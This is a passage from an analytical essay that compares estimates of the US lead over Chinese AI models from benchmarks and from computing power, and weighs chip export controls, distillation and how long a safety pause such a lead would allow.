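GPT-5.5 therefore has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, or about 93%. If V4 Pro solves an easier task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 99% of the time. If V4 Pro solves a harder task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 61% of the time. The same difference in ability thus produces a gap of about 9 percentage points on the easier task and 51 on the harder one.

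The difference also looks smaller in a benchmark's overall score, because most benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 Pro solves a third of the tasks 1% of the time, a third 50% of the time and a third 99% of the time. It would score 50% overall, and a model with 14 times its odds of solving each task would score only about 69%.

CAISI arrived at the eight-month gap by finding the American model that V4 Pro most resembled, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also drew a trend line through each country's record-setting models, and the American line runs about eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

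The margin of error on V4 Pro's rating is 28 points either way. If American models gained about 460 points in the eight months after GPT-5, then 28 points equal about half a month of progress, which is far less than the difference made by the choice of tests.

### Two months or eight

When CAISI fitted its scale, it weighted the five subjects equally and split each subject's weight equally among its benchmarks. The next table shows the weight of each of the nine benchmarks V4 Pro was tested on and the percentage of tasks each model solved.

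| Benchmark | Subject | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 20% | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 20% | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench | Software | 10% | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 10% | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 10% | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 10% | 96 | 91 | 90 |
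| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 Pro scored within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests and beat Opus 4.6 on each. But it trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond (difficult hacking-competition problems), ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) and PortBench (rewriting programs in another programming language).

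In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an analysis for the newsletter Interconnects, Brand and Lambert (2026) traced the large difference in ratings to these three benchmarks, which together carry half the weight. By a rough calculation, the weighted average score across all nine benchmarks is 83% for GPT-5.5, 71% for Opus 4.6 and 63% for V4 Pro. Without the three, and with the remaining subjects weighted equally, the averages are 89%, 85% and 84%. That puts V4 Pro within a point of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only about two months earlier.

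CAISI found the same two-month lag in DeepSeek's published results, where V4 Pro is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. DeepSeek itself reported a longer lag. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) put the model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier, and rated it better than GPT-5.2 at reasoning but slightly worse than GPT-5.4. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agentic work, V4 Pro only approached the level of Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025.

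### The effect of held-out tests

Developers cannot see the problems in a held-out test, so they cannot tune a model to them, and the problems and their solutions stay out of its training data. CAISI counts two of its nine benchmarks as held out: PortBench, which it built, and the version of ARC-AGI-2 it used, whose problems only a few outside parties may have seen.

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by seven points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 34 on the private PortBench, which suggests that keeping a benchmark secret affects the gap. But PortBench also separates the American models more widely, with GPT-5.5 beating Opus 4.6 by 18 points there and by two on SWE-bench Verified. Part of V4 Pro's deficit on PortBench may therefore arise because the test is harder and the best models still have room to pull ahead.

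The widest gap was on CTF-Archive, which is public, so secrecy cannot explain it. DeepSeek had not featured the benchmark in its own report, and V4 Pro may be weak at hacking. This result is less certain than the others because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the problems and estimated the rest of its score with the statistical model.

*How far behind are open models?* makes a broader comparison, using 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. For each score threshold, usually a multiple of 5%, it counts the months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so. Open-weight models lagged by eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. Limiting the comparison to Chinese open-weight models made little difference for the period after July 2024.

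The figure from private benchmarks may be too high. Private testers often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. American companies have also had more exposure to some supposedly private problems. OpenAI funded the mathematics test FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, and testers send the ARC-AGI puzzles to American developers' own servers. Even so, private and public benchmarks both show that the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since, so CAISI's result is unlikely to come only from its unusual tests.

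CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4 Pro on servers it rented, with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty installation probably did not cause the low scores on other benchmarks.

### Objections to the tests

Eric Hartford, who makes open models with few restrictions, called the September 2025 comparison a "political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He complained that nobody could reproduce results from secret benchmarks. He also argued that a government trying to promote American AI had an interest in making a Chinese competitor look bad.

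The complaint about secrecy is fair, but developers can tune their models to a test that is fully open to inspection. The secret tests also matter less to the overall result than Hartford suggests, because V3.1 and V4 Pro also did badly on public hacking tests.

CAISI has a conflict of interest, and Lutnick's triumphant statement made it look worse. CAISI reports that it fixed its set of benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance, which would have prevented it from dropping those on which DeepSeek did well. Outsiders have to take its word for this, and a set fixed in advance can still be poorly chosen. A tester could reasonably have given abstract reasoning less than a fifth of the weight, or hacking more. Still, CAISI published several results that favor DeepSeek, including V4 Pro's lead over Opus 4.6 in mathematics.

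CAISI also found V4 Pro relatively cheap. In September 2025 it had reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. Hartford took this as a claim about price per token and objected that CAISI had given no method for it. CAISI's claim was about the cost of reaching similar results, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses.

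CAISI compared the cost of running V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, which it chose because every other American model was either significantly worse on public tests or significantly more expensive per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The comparison covers only tasks that both models solved. It leaves out money spent on failed attempts, so it may not match what a customer would pay.

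Brand and Lambert object that CAISI gave every model the same simple tools and a fixed allowance of tokens, while programmers use models inside specialized software, such as Claude Code, that developers train them to use. Identical conditions make the comparison easier to interpret, but they may not show what each model can do at its best. It is unclear which country's models would gain more from better tools. Brand and Lambert also disagree about the size of the real gap, and Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead.

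They also point out that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. This probably didn't disadvantage V4 Pro much, because CAISI's method lowered the American scores too. According to a comment on *How far behind are open models?*, the official scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are both about six points higher than CAISI's.

### A shorter lag two months later

In June 2026, CAISI's public comparisons nearly ended. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order, which called for a classified process to measure the hacking ability of advanced models. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing and praised its public comparisons of Chinese and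 American models. If the comparisons became secret, officials could still use them to plan a slowdown, but companies would have to trust the government's estimate of the lead.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released on June 16, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6 from February. Those dates imply lags of about six months overall and four months in hacking. Later that month, CAISI and its British counterpart found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but still well behind the newest American models.

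The estimated Chinese lag fell from eight months to six, but this may be due more to changes in the tests than to Chinese progress. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on every benchmark they both took except CTF-Archive, where GLM-5.2 was seven points ahead. If GLM-5.2 had matched only GPT-5, as V4 Pro did, its lag would have been about ten months, because Z.ai released it almost two months after V4 Pro. The new assessment's list of benchmarks left out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests, and added ExploitBench, a hacking test that V4 Pro had not taken. A planner who compared only the two headline figures could overlook these changes and conclude that China had closed the gap by two months.

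GLM-5.2 also did worse on held-out tests than its developer's claims suggested. Z.ai placed the model's programming ability between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

### The delay that eight months would allow

The last table applies the same two-month reserve to each estimate. Its last column shows where the leader would stand after the six-month delay that Aschenbrenner proposed.

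| Estimate | Lag in months | Delay allowed | After a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro, from DeepSeek's published scores | about 2 | none | 4 months behind |
| V4 Pro, DeepSeek's own estimate | 3 to 6 | 1 to 4 months | 3 months behind to level |
| V4 Pro, CAISI | about 8 | about 6 months | 2 months ahead |
| GLM-5.2 overall, CAISI | about 6 | about 4 months | level |
| GLM-5.2 in hacking, CAISI | about 4 | about 2 months | 2 months behind |

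The eight-month lead that CAISI estimated would be long enough for the six-month delay, but only two months would remain, which Aschenbrenner thought gave no margin for safety. The held-out tests make eight months a more believable estimate than two for V4 Pro's lag in general ability. However, a government worried about a particular danger needs to know the lag in that skill, and GLM-5.2 was closer to the American frontier in hacking than it was overall. A six-month pause would have been about four months too long to keep a lead in cyberweapons.

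## Leads calculated from computing power

Epoch AI and CAISI tested finished models and measured an American lead of seven or eight months. Other analysts calculate the lead from the chips each country has, and they get one to two years. In November 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander used such a calculation to argue that safety rules would barely shorten the American lead. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that American chips could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if the United States stopped Chinese companies from getting around its export controls.

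### What a tenfold advantage is worth

Alexander published *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He puts American AI computing power at about ten times China's and equates this with a lead of one to two years, or between half and all of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If every further factor of ten is worth the same again, then

lead in months = log₁₀(American compute ÷ Chinese compute) × 12 to 24

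The base-10 logarithm is 1 for a tenfold advantage in computing power and about 0.3 for a twofold one, so a twofold advantage gives a lead of about four to seven months.

Alexander does not say how he got one to two years, but Aschenbrenner's estimates of threefold yearly growth from compute and about threefold from better methods would produce both ends of the range. A rival with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods would be about a year behind. Compute alone takes about two years to grow tenfold, so the rival would be about two years behind if its methods were also that old. Alexander believes that advances in one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen, which favors the one-year end.

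### The cost of safety rules

The rules Alexander has in mind are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. They would make the largest AI companies publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

He bases his estimate of testing costs on two nonprofits that test AI models, METR and Apollo Research, whose budgets he puts at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company to do similar work. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion or more, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. He expects safety campaigners to ask next for outside audits and checks on where chips are, which might add another 1%.

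A 2% increase in cost means that the same money buys a slightly smaller training run:

10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8

log₁₀(10 ÷ 9.8) × 12 to 24 ≈ 0.11 to 0.21 months

The rules would therefore shorten the lead by three to six days, close to the estimated effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay in late 2026. If a tenfold advantage in computing power corresponds to only the seven months that Epoch AI measured, the rules would shorten the lead by about two days.

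Alexander also considers a case in which the cost estimate is ten times too low and there are ten such sets of rules. Each set would then add 10% to the cost of training, so together they would double it and cut the advantage from tenfold to fivefold. That would shorten the lead by four to seven months, enough to matter in a close race.

Alexander's calculation covers disclosure and testing rules. He excludes a pause because most people who want one want China to pause too. Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would reduce the American lead by at least 30 times as much as these rules would. By Alexander's conversion, it would be like cutting the American compute advantage from tenfold to between three and six times. A country one to two years ahead would still have a lead of at least six months after such a delay. With the leads that Epoch AI and CAISI measured, the United States would be only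 one or two months ahead.

### Smuggled and exported chips

Alexander thinks chip exports matter far more than safety rules. He relies on *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the think tank Institute for Progress on Nvidia's proposed B30A chip. The B30A would have half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 at about half the price. Buyers can link many chips together, so a Chinese company could match an American cluster of B300s by buying twice as many B30As, at about 20% more cost.

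The Institute for Progress projected how much computing power each country would add in 2026. It expected American companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, with three-quarters going to the United States and the rest to its partners. China would make the equivalent of 167,000:

(6.89 million × 0.75) ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

China's own production is so small that even modest smuggling changes the ratio greatly. If smugglers diverted 4% of American production, the share the Institute estimated for 2024, China would get another 276,000 B300-equivalents and the American advantage would fall to a factor of between 11 and 12. The table converts the Institute's scenarios into months of lead at Alexander's rate and subtracts the usual two-month reserve.

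| Scenario for 2026 | US advantage in new compute | Lead in months | Delay allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 times | 18 to 36 | 16 to 34 months |
| No exports, 4% smuggled | 11.2 to 11.7 times | 13 to 26 | 11 to 24 months |
| Conservative B30A sales | 3.3 to 4.0 times | 6 to 14 | 4 to 12 months |
| Baseline B30A sales | 1.7 to 2.4 times | 3 to 9 | 1 to 7 months |
| Aggressive sales by all US chip companies | from 1.6 times to a Chinese advantage of 1.1 times | 5 ahead to 1 behind | at most 3 months |

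In this calculation, smuggling alone shortens the American lead by five to ten months, compared with three to six days for all of Alexander's safety rules. Checks on the location of chips would both improve safety and help preserve the lead. If they stopped 3% of the smuggling, they would recover the time lost to the rules.

The ratios in the table cover only chips added in 2026, so they exaggerate how quickly the lead would change. The Institute put the existing American advantage in AI supercomputers at about fivefold, half of Alexander's figure, and expected the stock of Nvidia chips to grow 2.3-fold in 2026. If the whole American stock grew that fast, a year without exports or smuggling would raise the overall advantage from five times to about nine and a half. A year of baseline B30A sales, with American purchases unaffected, would instead lower it from five times to about three. The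 difference between these two outcomes still amounts to six to 12 months of lead.

Supporters of chip sales argue that the sales would take customers from Huawei and slow the growth of China's chip industry. The Institute replied that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, and that Beijing would reserve part of the market for Huawei. Beijing's later reluctance to import Nvidia's H200 supports the second point. Alexander also finds it inconsistent to oppose safety rules for the sake of the race while supporting chip exports, as he says the White House adviser David Sacks did.

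The Trump administration refused to allow sales of the B30A but decided to allow sales of the older H200. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, began reviewing license applications for chips of this class case by case instead of presuming it would deny them. In a second report, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute had estimated that unlimited H200 sales would cut the American advantage in new compute to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, or a lead of one to 20 months. The size of the lead depended mainly on how many chips China bought and how well American companies used the newer chips' faster low-precision arithmetic.

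The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also considered quantity decisive, contrasting sales of a few hundred thousand H200-class chips with sales of several million. Based on the Institute's production figures and assuming no smuggling, selling 300,000 H200s would shorten the American lead by two to four months, and selling two million would shorten it by seven to 15 months. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* argues that the January rules move toward managing the volume of sales but still do not protect the American advantage over China.

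### Anthropic's target for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that American models are "at least several months ahead" of Chinese ones. It describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States closes the gaps in its controls, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing. Chinese models match the American models of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls, and China stays a few months behind.

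The lead of 12 to 24 months is a target, and Anthropic does not show how it arrived at that range. But it cites a study estimating that stronger controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, which is a lead of 12.5 to 25 months by Alexander's conversion. If the policies worked, the target lead would allow a delay of 10 to 22 months in 2028, with two months kept in reserve.

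The company wants the lead partly for safety. It argues that a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate. A long lead would give democracies time to set rules for AI and a stronger position in safety talks with China.

Smuggling is the first channel Anthropic wants to close. Anthropic cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others, who are accused of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Institute for Progress estimates that a server with eight B300 chips costs $530,000. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 38,000 chips, more than a fifth of what the Institute expected China to make in 2026. The servers may have held older chips, so the amount of compute could be smaller. Anthropic also cites government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest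 model on banned American chips.

Chinese companies also rent American chips abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their best models in Southeast Asian data centers. This was legal because the export rules covered chip sales but not remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend the rules to remote use, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic's paper appeared in May.

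Anthropic says Chinese companies have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers for distillation. It cites an article in Chinese state-owned media calling the practice a "back door" that the country's AI companies depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who said it saved the companies from building their own data. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that this kind of distillation is illegal and to help American companies share information about it. It also wants tighter controls on chipmaking machines and more money for enforcement.

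These policies would help Anthropic's business by weakening cheaper competitors and protecting the models it sells, and the paper also recommends that the government promote American AI abroad. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, told a Senate subcommittee that investors had made Anthropic the world's fourth most valuable private company (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He also testified that it had stopped serving companies majority-owned from China, wherever they are located, which presumably cost it customers.

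Anthropic's evidence for smuggling and foreign data centers comes mostly from prosecutors and journalists, so its commercial interest is less of a concern there. Its case on distillation depends more on its own reports, because outsiders cannot see the suspicious accounts.

### Why ten times the compute looks like seven months

By Alexander's conversion, a lag of seven or eight months corresponds to a compute advantage of two to five times. The tenfold figure for the national advantage may be too high, or the wrong number to use, which may partly explain why the calculated lead is longer than the measured one. The Institute for Progress's fivefold figure converts to a lead of eight to 17 months, and the lower end matches CAISI's estimate.

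Individual companies train models, so the lead can be calculated from companies' computing power rather than countries'. Amodei's estimate that DeepSeek had a half to a third as many chips as the major American AI companies implies a lead of four to 11 months, a range that includes both measured lags. The estimate is from January 2025 and rests partly on unconfirmed reports, but it suggests that much of the American advantage comes from having more large AI companies, which does not put any one model further ahead.

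China may also have more chips than the usual estimates. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. A server with eight H200s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts could power roughly a million H200s. CNAS had estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024.

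American companies use some of their compute to answer customers' questions instead of building better models. Suppose they use 60% of it to serve customers and Chinese companies use 20%. A tenfold advantage in total compute would then give American companies only a fivefold advantage in compute for research and training, and the lead would shrink by four to seven months. No public figures show whether the real shares differ this much. OpenAI used most of its compute for research in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which weakens this explanation. Carnegie also notes that serving customers brings in money for more chips.

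Chips that serve customers could still matter in an intelligence explosion, because a company could switch them to running automated AI researchers. The Institute for Progress suggests that this compute could become key to a larger lead. If so, tests of today's models would understate the advantage the United States would have when Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 expected the leader to need a pause.

Shared methods and fast growth also make a tenfold advantage worth fewer months. Amodei's growth rates from early 2025, a fourfold yearly fall in costs and a tenfold rise in spending, together multiply what a leading company can train by 40 each year:

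12 × log 10 ÷ log 40 ≈ 7.5 months

A rival with the same methods and a tenth of the money would therefore be seven and a half months behind, almost exactly the lag that Epoch AI and CAISI found. The match is partly luck, since both growth rates are rough and spending is not the same as compute. But it shows that a large compute advantage can amount to only a short lead when the frontier advances quickly. If spending grows more slowly in future, the same advantage will amount to a longer lead.

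Greater Chinese efficiency is a weaker explanation. Alexander argues that Chinese models are no more compute-efficient than American ones and that most claims to the contrary come from miscounting chips. Anthropic adds that finding better methods takes many experiments, so the country with more chips should find more such methods. A possible counterexample is Z.ai's claim, reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, perform like models with two to three trillion. However, CAISI found that an earlier GLM model did worse at programming than Z.ai had suggested, and a smaller model does not necessarily take less compute to train.

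In July 2026 Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been "a year to 18 months" without copying through distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). By these estimates, distillation would have saved Chinese companies six to nine months, but the report gives no method for his estimate of the time saved. Chhabra also said that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week for involvement in distillation.

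Adding the six to nine months that Chhabra attributes to distillation to the measured lag of seven or eight months gives 13 to 17 months, well within Alexander's range. Distillation could therefore account for the whole discrepancy. The way American companies divide their chips or the speed at which the frontier moves could also account for it, but these explanations cannot all account for the whole discrepancy at once. The division of chips and the spread of published methods have better support than Chhabra's figure, because they do not depend on private data from a company with an interest in the answer. Distillation probably shortens the lag too, but by fewer months than he suggests.

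How the United States could best lengthen the lead depends on the explanation. If copying is the main cause, blocking it could add half a year. If the main cause is that American companies split their chips, blocking copying will add little, and pooling compute, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, would add more. Blocking distillation would also make China more of an independent rival, so China would slow down less when the leader slows down.

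### The rule on renting chips abroad

In November 2026 the US government acted on one of Anthropic's three channels. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center in any country if the supplier knows it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The bureau reviews applications case by case. A data center that buys chips for other customers also needs a license if it later starts renting them to Chinese companies on this scale.

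The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the limit in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that the export rules use for chips. An H100 has about 15,800 units:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of the same generation, and the largest models now need tens or hundreds of thousands. A Chinese company cannot stay under the limit by splitting a training run among linked data centers, because the limit applies to them together. It could try to hide who the customer is, so the rule requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers.

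Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face "future export restrictions". This threat works best against operators that want to buy more American chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these arrangements contestable, so some operators may challenge them.

Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes for smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. A second exemption covers systems that recommend products or posts to users. Alibaba and ByteDance both run large systems of this kind, and an inspector might struggle to tell whether the chips are also used to train language models.

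The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, rather than the bureau itself. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this before. The rule is provisional, and the public can comment on it until January 19, 2027.

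### Forecasts of a wider gap

People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the company usually releases a major model every six months and expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. A company's lag keeps growing until its next release. If it is five months behind at each release, it would be 11 months behind just before the next one on a six-month schedule, and 17 months behind on a 12-month schedule. China's overall lag would grow less, because another Chinese company might release a better model in between.

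Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. One anonymous source attributed the delay partly to American companies' better defenses against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. This is some of the best evidence that distillation matters, since blocking it apparently slowed the release. But it is a single account, and it does not separate the effect of the defenses from the ordinary difficulty of training a much larger model.

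Moonshot turned to copying Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Defenses at two companies may therefore do little while a nearly equal American model can still be copied.

The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) predicts that the restrictions will widen the performance gap, but gives no number of months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the lag could reach nine months. That is only one month more than CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, and three months less than the low end of Anthropic's target. A nine-month lead with two months held in reserve would allow a seven-month delay.

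The effect depends on enforcement and on how Chinese companies adapt. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or canceled after the rule, so the rule affected the market within weeks. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese companies may move training to chips inside China and use foreign data centers to run their finished models. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, the research firm Rhodium Group considers strict enforcement and a deal with Beijing, but thinks a middle path is more likely than either.

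Chips already in China will stay there whatever the US government decides. Chinese companies could keep training on them, as DeepSeek did with its H800s, well into 2027, so the rule may add little to the American lead by then.

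## Kimi K3 and the dispute over the gap

The November rule came four months after a Chinese release that had convinced some analysts that the American lead was almost gone. Before that release, most estimates published in 2026 put China between six months and a year behind. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated the gap at about six months. In May, Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. David Sacks, who had left the White House by then, said in June that the American lead was six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Kyle Chan testified to a House committee in April that Chinese models lagged by "several months or more".

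With two months in reserve, a six-month lead allows a four-month delay and a 12-month lead allows ten. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had already raised doubts about leads of this size in June. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* says GLM-5.2's benchmark scores undermined a Western consensus that Chinese models were at least six months behind. However, CAISI later estimated that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind.

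### What Moonshot released

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its weights ten days later. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), K3 has 896 experts and selects 16 for each token, so it uses about 104 billion parameters at a time. This is more than twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro uses and makes K3 expensive to run. Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3, unlike R1, was not a cheaper substitute for American models.

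The strongest American models on the market were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 came out in June. All three models were at most seven weeks old. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and by scaling01's count K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3*, acknowledged that the model's overall performance "still trails" that of Fable 5 and Sol. Some press coverage was less careful. Fortune (2026), citing Moonshot, wrote that K3 had "substantially outperformed" Sol.

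Outside testers also placed K3 near the top. It scored 57 on an index of economically useful tasks from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Fable 5 at 60 and Sol at 59. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) called this comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. K3 also came second to Fable 5 on a private test of office work, but it took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

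K3 took first place for front-end programming, which means building the parts of a website that visitors see, on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' work. The Decoder gives ratings of 1,679 for K3, 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for Sol. On Arena's scale, as on CAISI's, 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one:

10^((1,679 − 1,631) ÷ 400) ≈ 1.3

Excluding ties, voters should therefore prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. This advantage is modest and covers only one kind of programming.

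### From months to weeks

On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate K3's reliability in real work. But a later Axios article, *China just erased America's AI lead*, relied mainly on K3's Arena results to declare that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Fortune reported that many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come this close for another six months.

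Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies competition with China at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in *China has caught up in frontier AI* that K3 had overturned the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month lag. He put the new gap at "something approaching a matter of weeks" (quoted in Flanders-China, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). He was less sure when he spoke to the South China Morning Post, saying he didn't think anybody truly knew what was going on (quoted in Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*).

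Artificial Analysis's popular index gives a lag of weeks. K3 scored between Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, which had been out for 37 days. From this, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. But a preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index put the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI's own scores later gave the same range.

The two indexes give different results because they weight skills differently. Agentic tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and scaling01 thinks it measures everyday usefulness more than general ability. The Epoch index gives more weight to solving difficult problems, and K3 did poorly on some of these. It solved about 39% of the hardest problems in the mathematics test FrontierMath, according to The Decoder, while some American models solved close to 90%. In Epoch AI's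 first FrontierMath results, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

Several other analysts thought the gap was still months long. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at four months or more, with a median guess of six. He took three months as the minimum because K3 was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched 100 days earlier. He quotes Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of about eight months, which is based on the quality of K3's pre-training. Mowshowitz thought K3 was closer to American models in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and carry out tasks.

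Mowshowitz also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had joined OpenAI. Ball found K3 about as good at programming as the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, which implies a lag of roughly three and a half to six and a half months. Ball's employer competes with Moonshot, but he praised K3 and did not think copying could explain away its performance.

The table subtracts a two-month reserve from each estimate, again assuming an independent rival and no leaks.

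| Estimate for K3, July 2026 | Lag in months | Delay allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk | "a matter of weeks" | none |
| scaling01, from the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 | none |
| Ball, from programming sessions | about 3.5 to 6.5 | 1.5 to 4.5 months |
| scaling01, from the preliminary Epoch index | 4.4 to 5.3 | 2.4 to 3.3 months |
| Mowshowitz, overall | at least 4, median 6 | at least 2 months, median 4 |
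| Greenblatt, mainly from pre-training | about 8 | about 6 months |

If Fedasiuk is right, the United States would lose its entire lead over China by delaying for a few weeks. In scaling01's version of the claim, it would take five to seven weeks.

Mowshowitz saw K3 as a continuation of earlier Chinese progress. Its preliminary Epoch score was exactly on the Chinese trend line, and he attributed many of its gains to its size. Moonshot had gone from about one trillion parameters to 2.8 trillion, and he expected that the company would need a while to repeat an increase like that. He also thought that even if China was fewer months behind, it might have no less progress to make up, because AI was advancing faster.

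He read the preliminary Epoch scores as placing K3 behind OpenAI and Anthropic but ahead of Google, Meta and SpaceX. The American lead in July therefore depended on two companies. If both had stopped, no other American developer's released models could have kept the country ahead.

### The joint hacking tests

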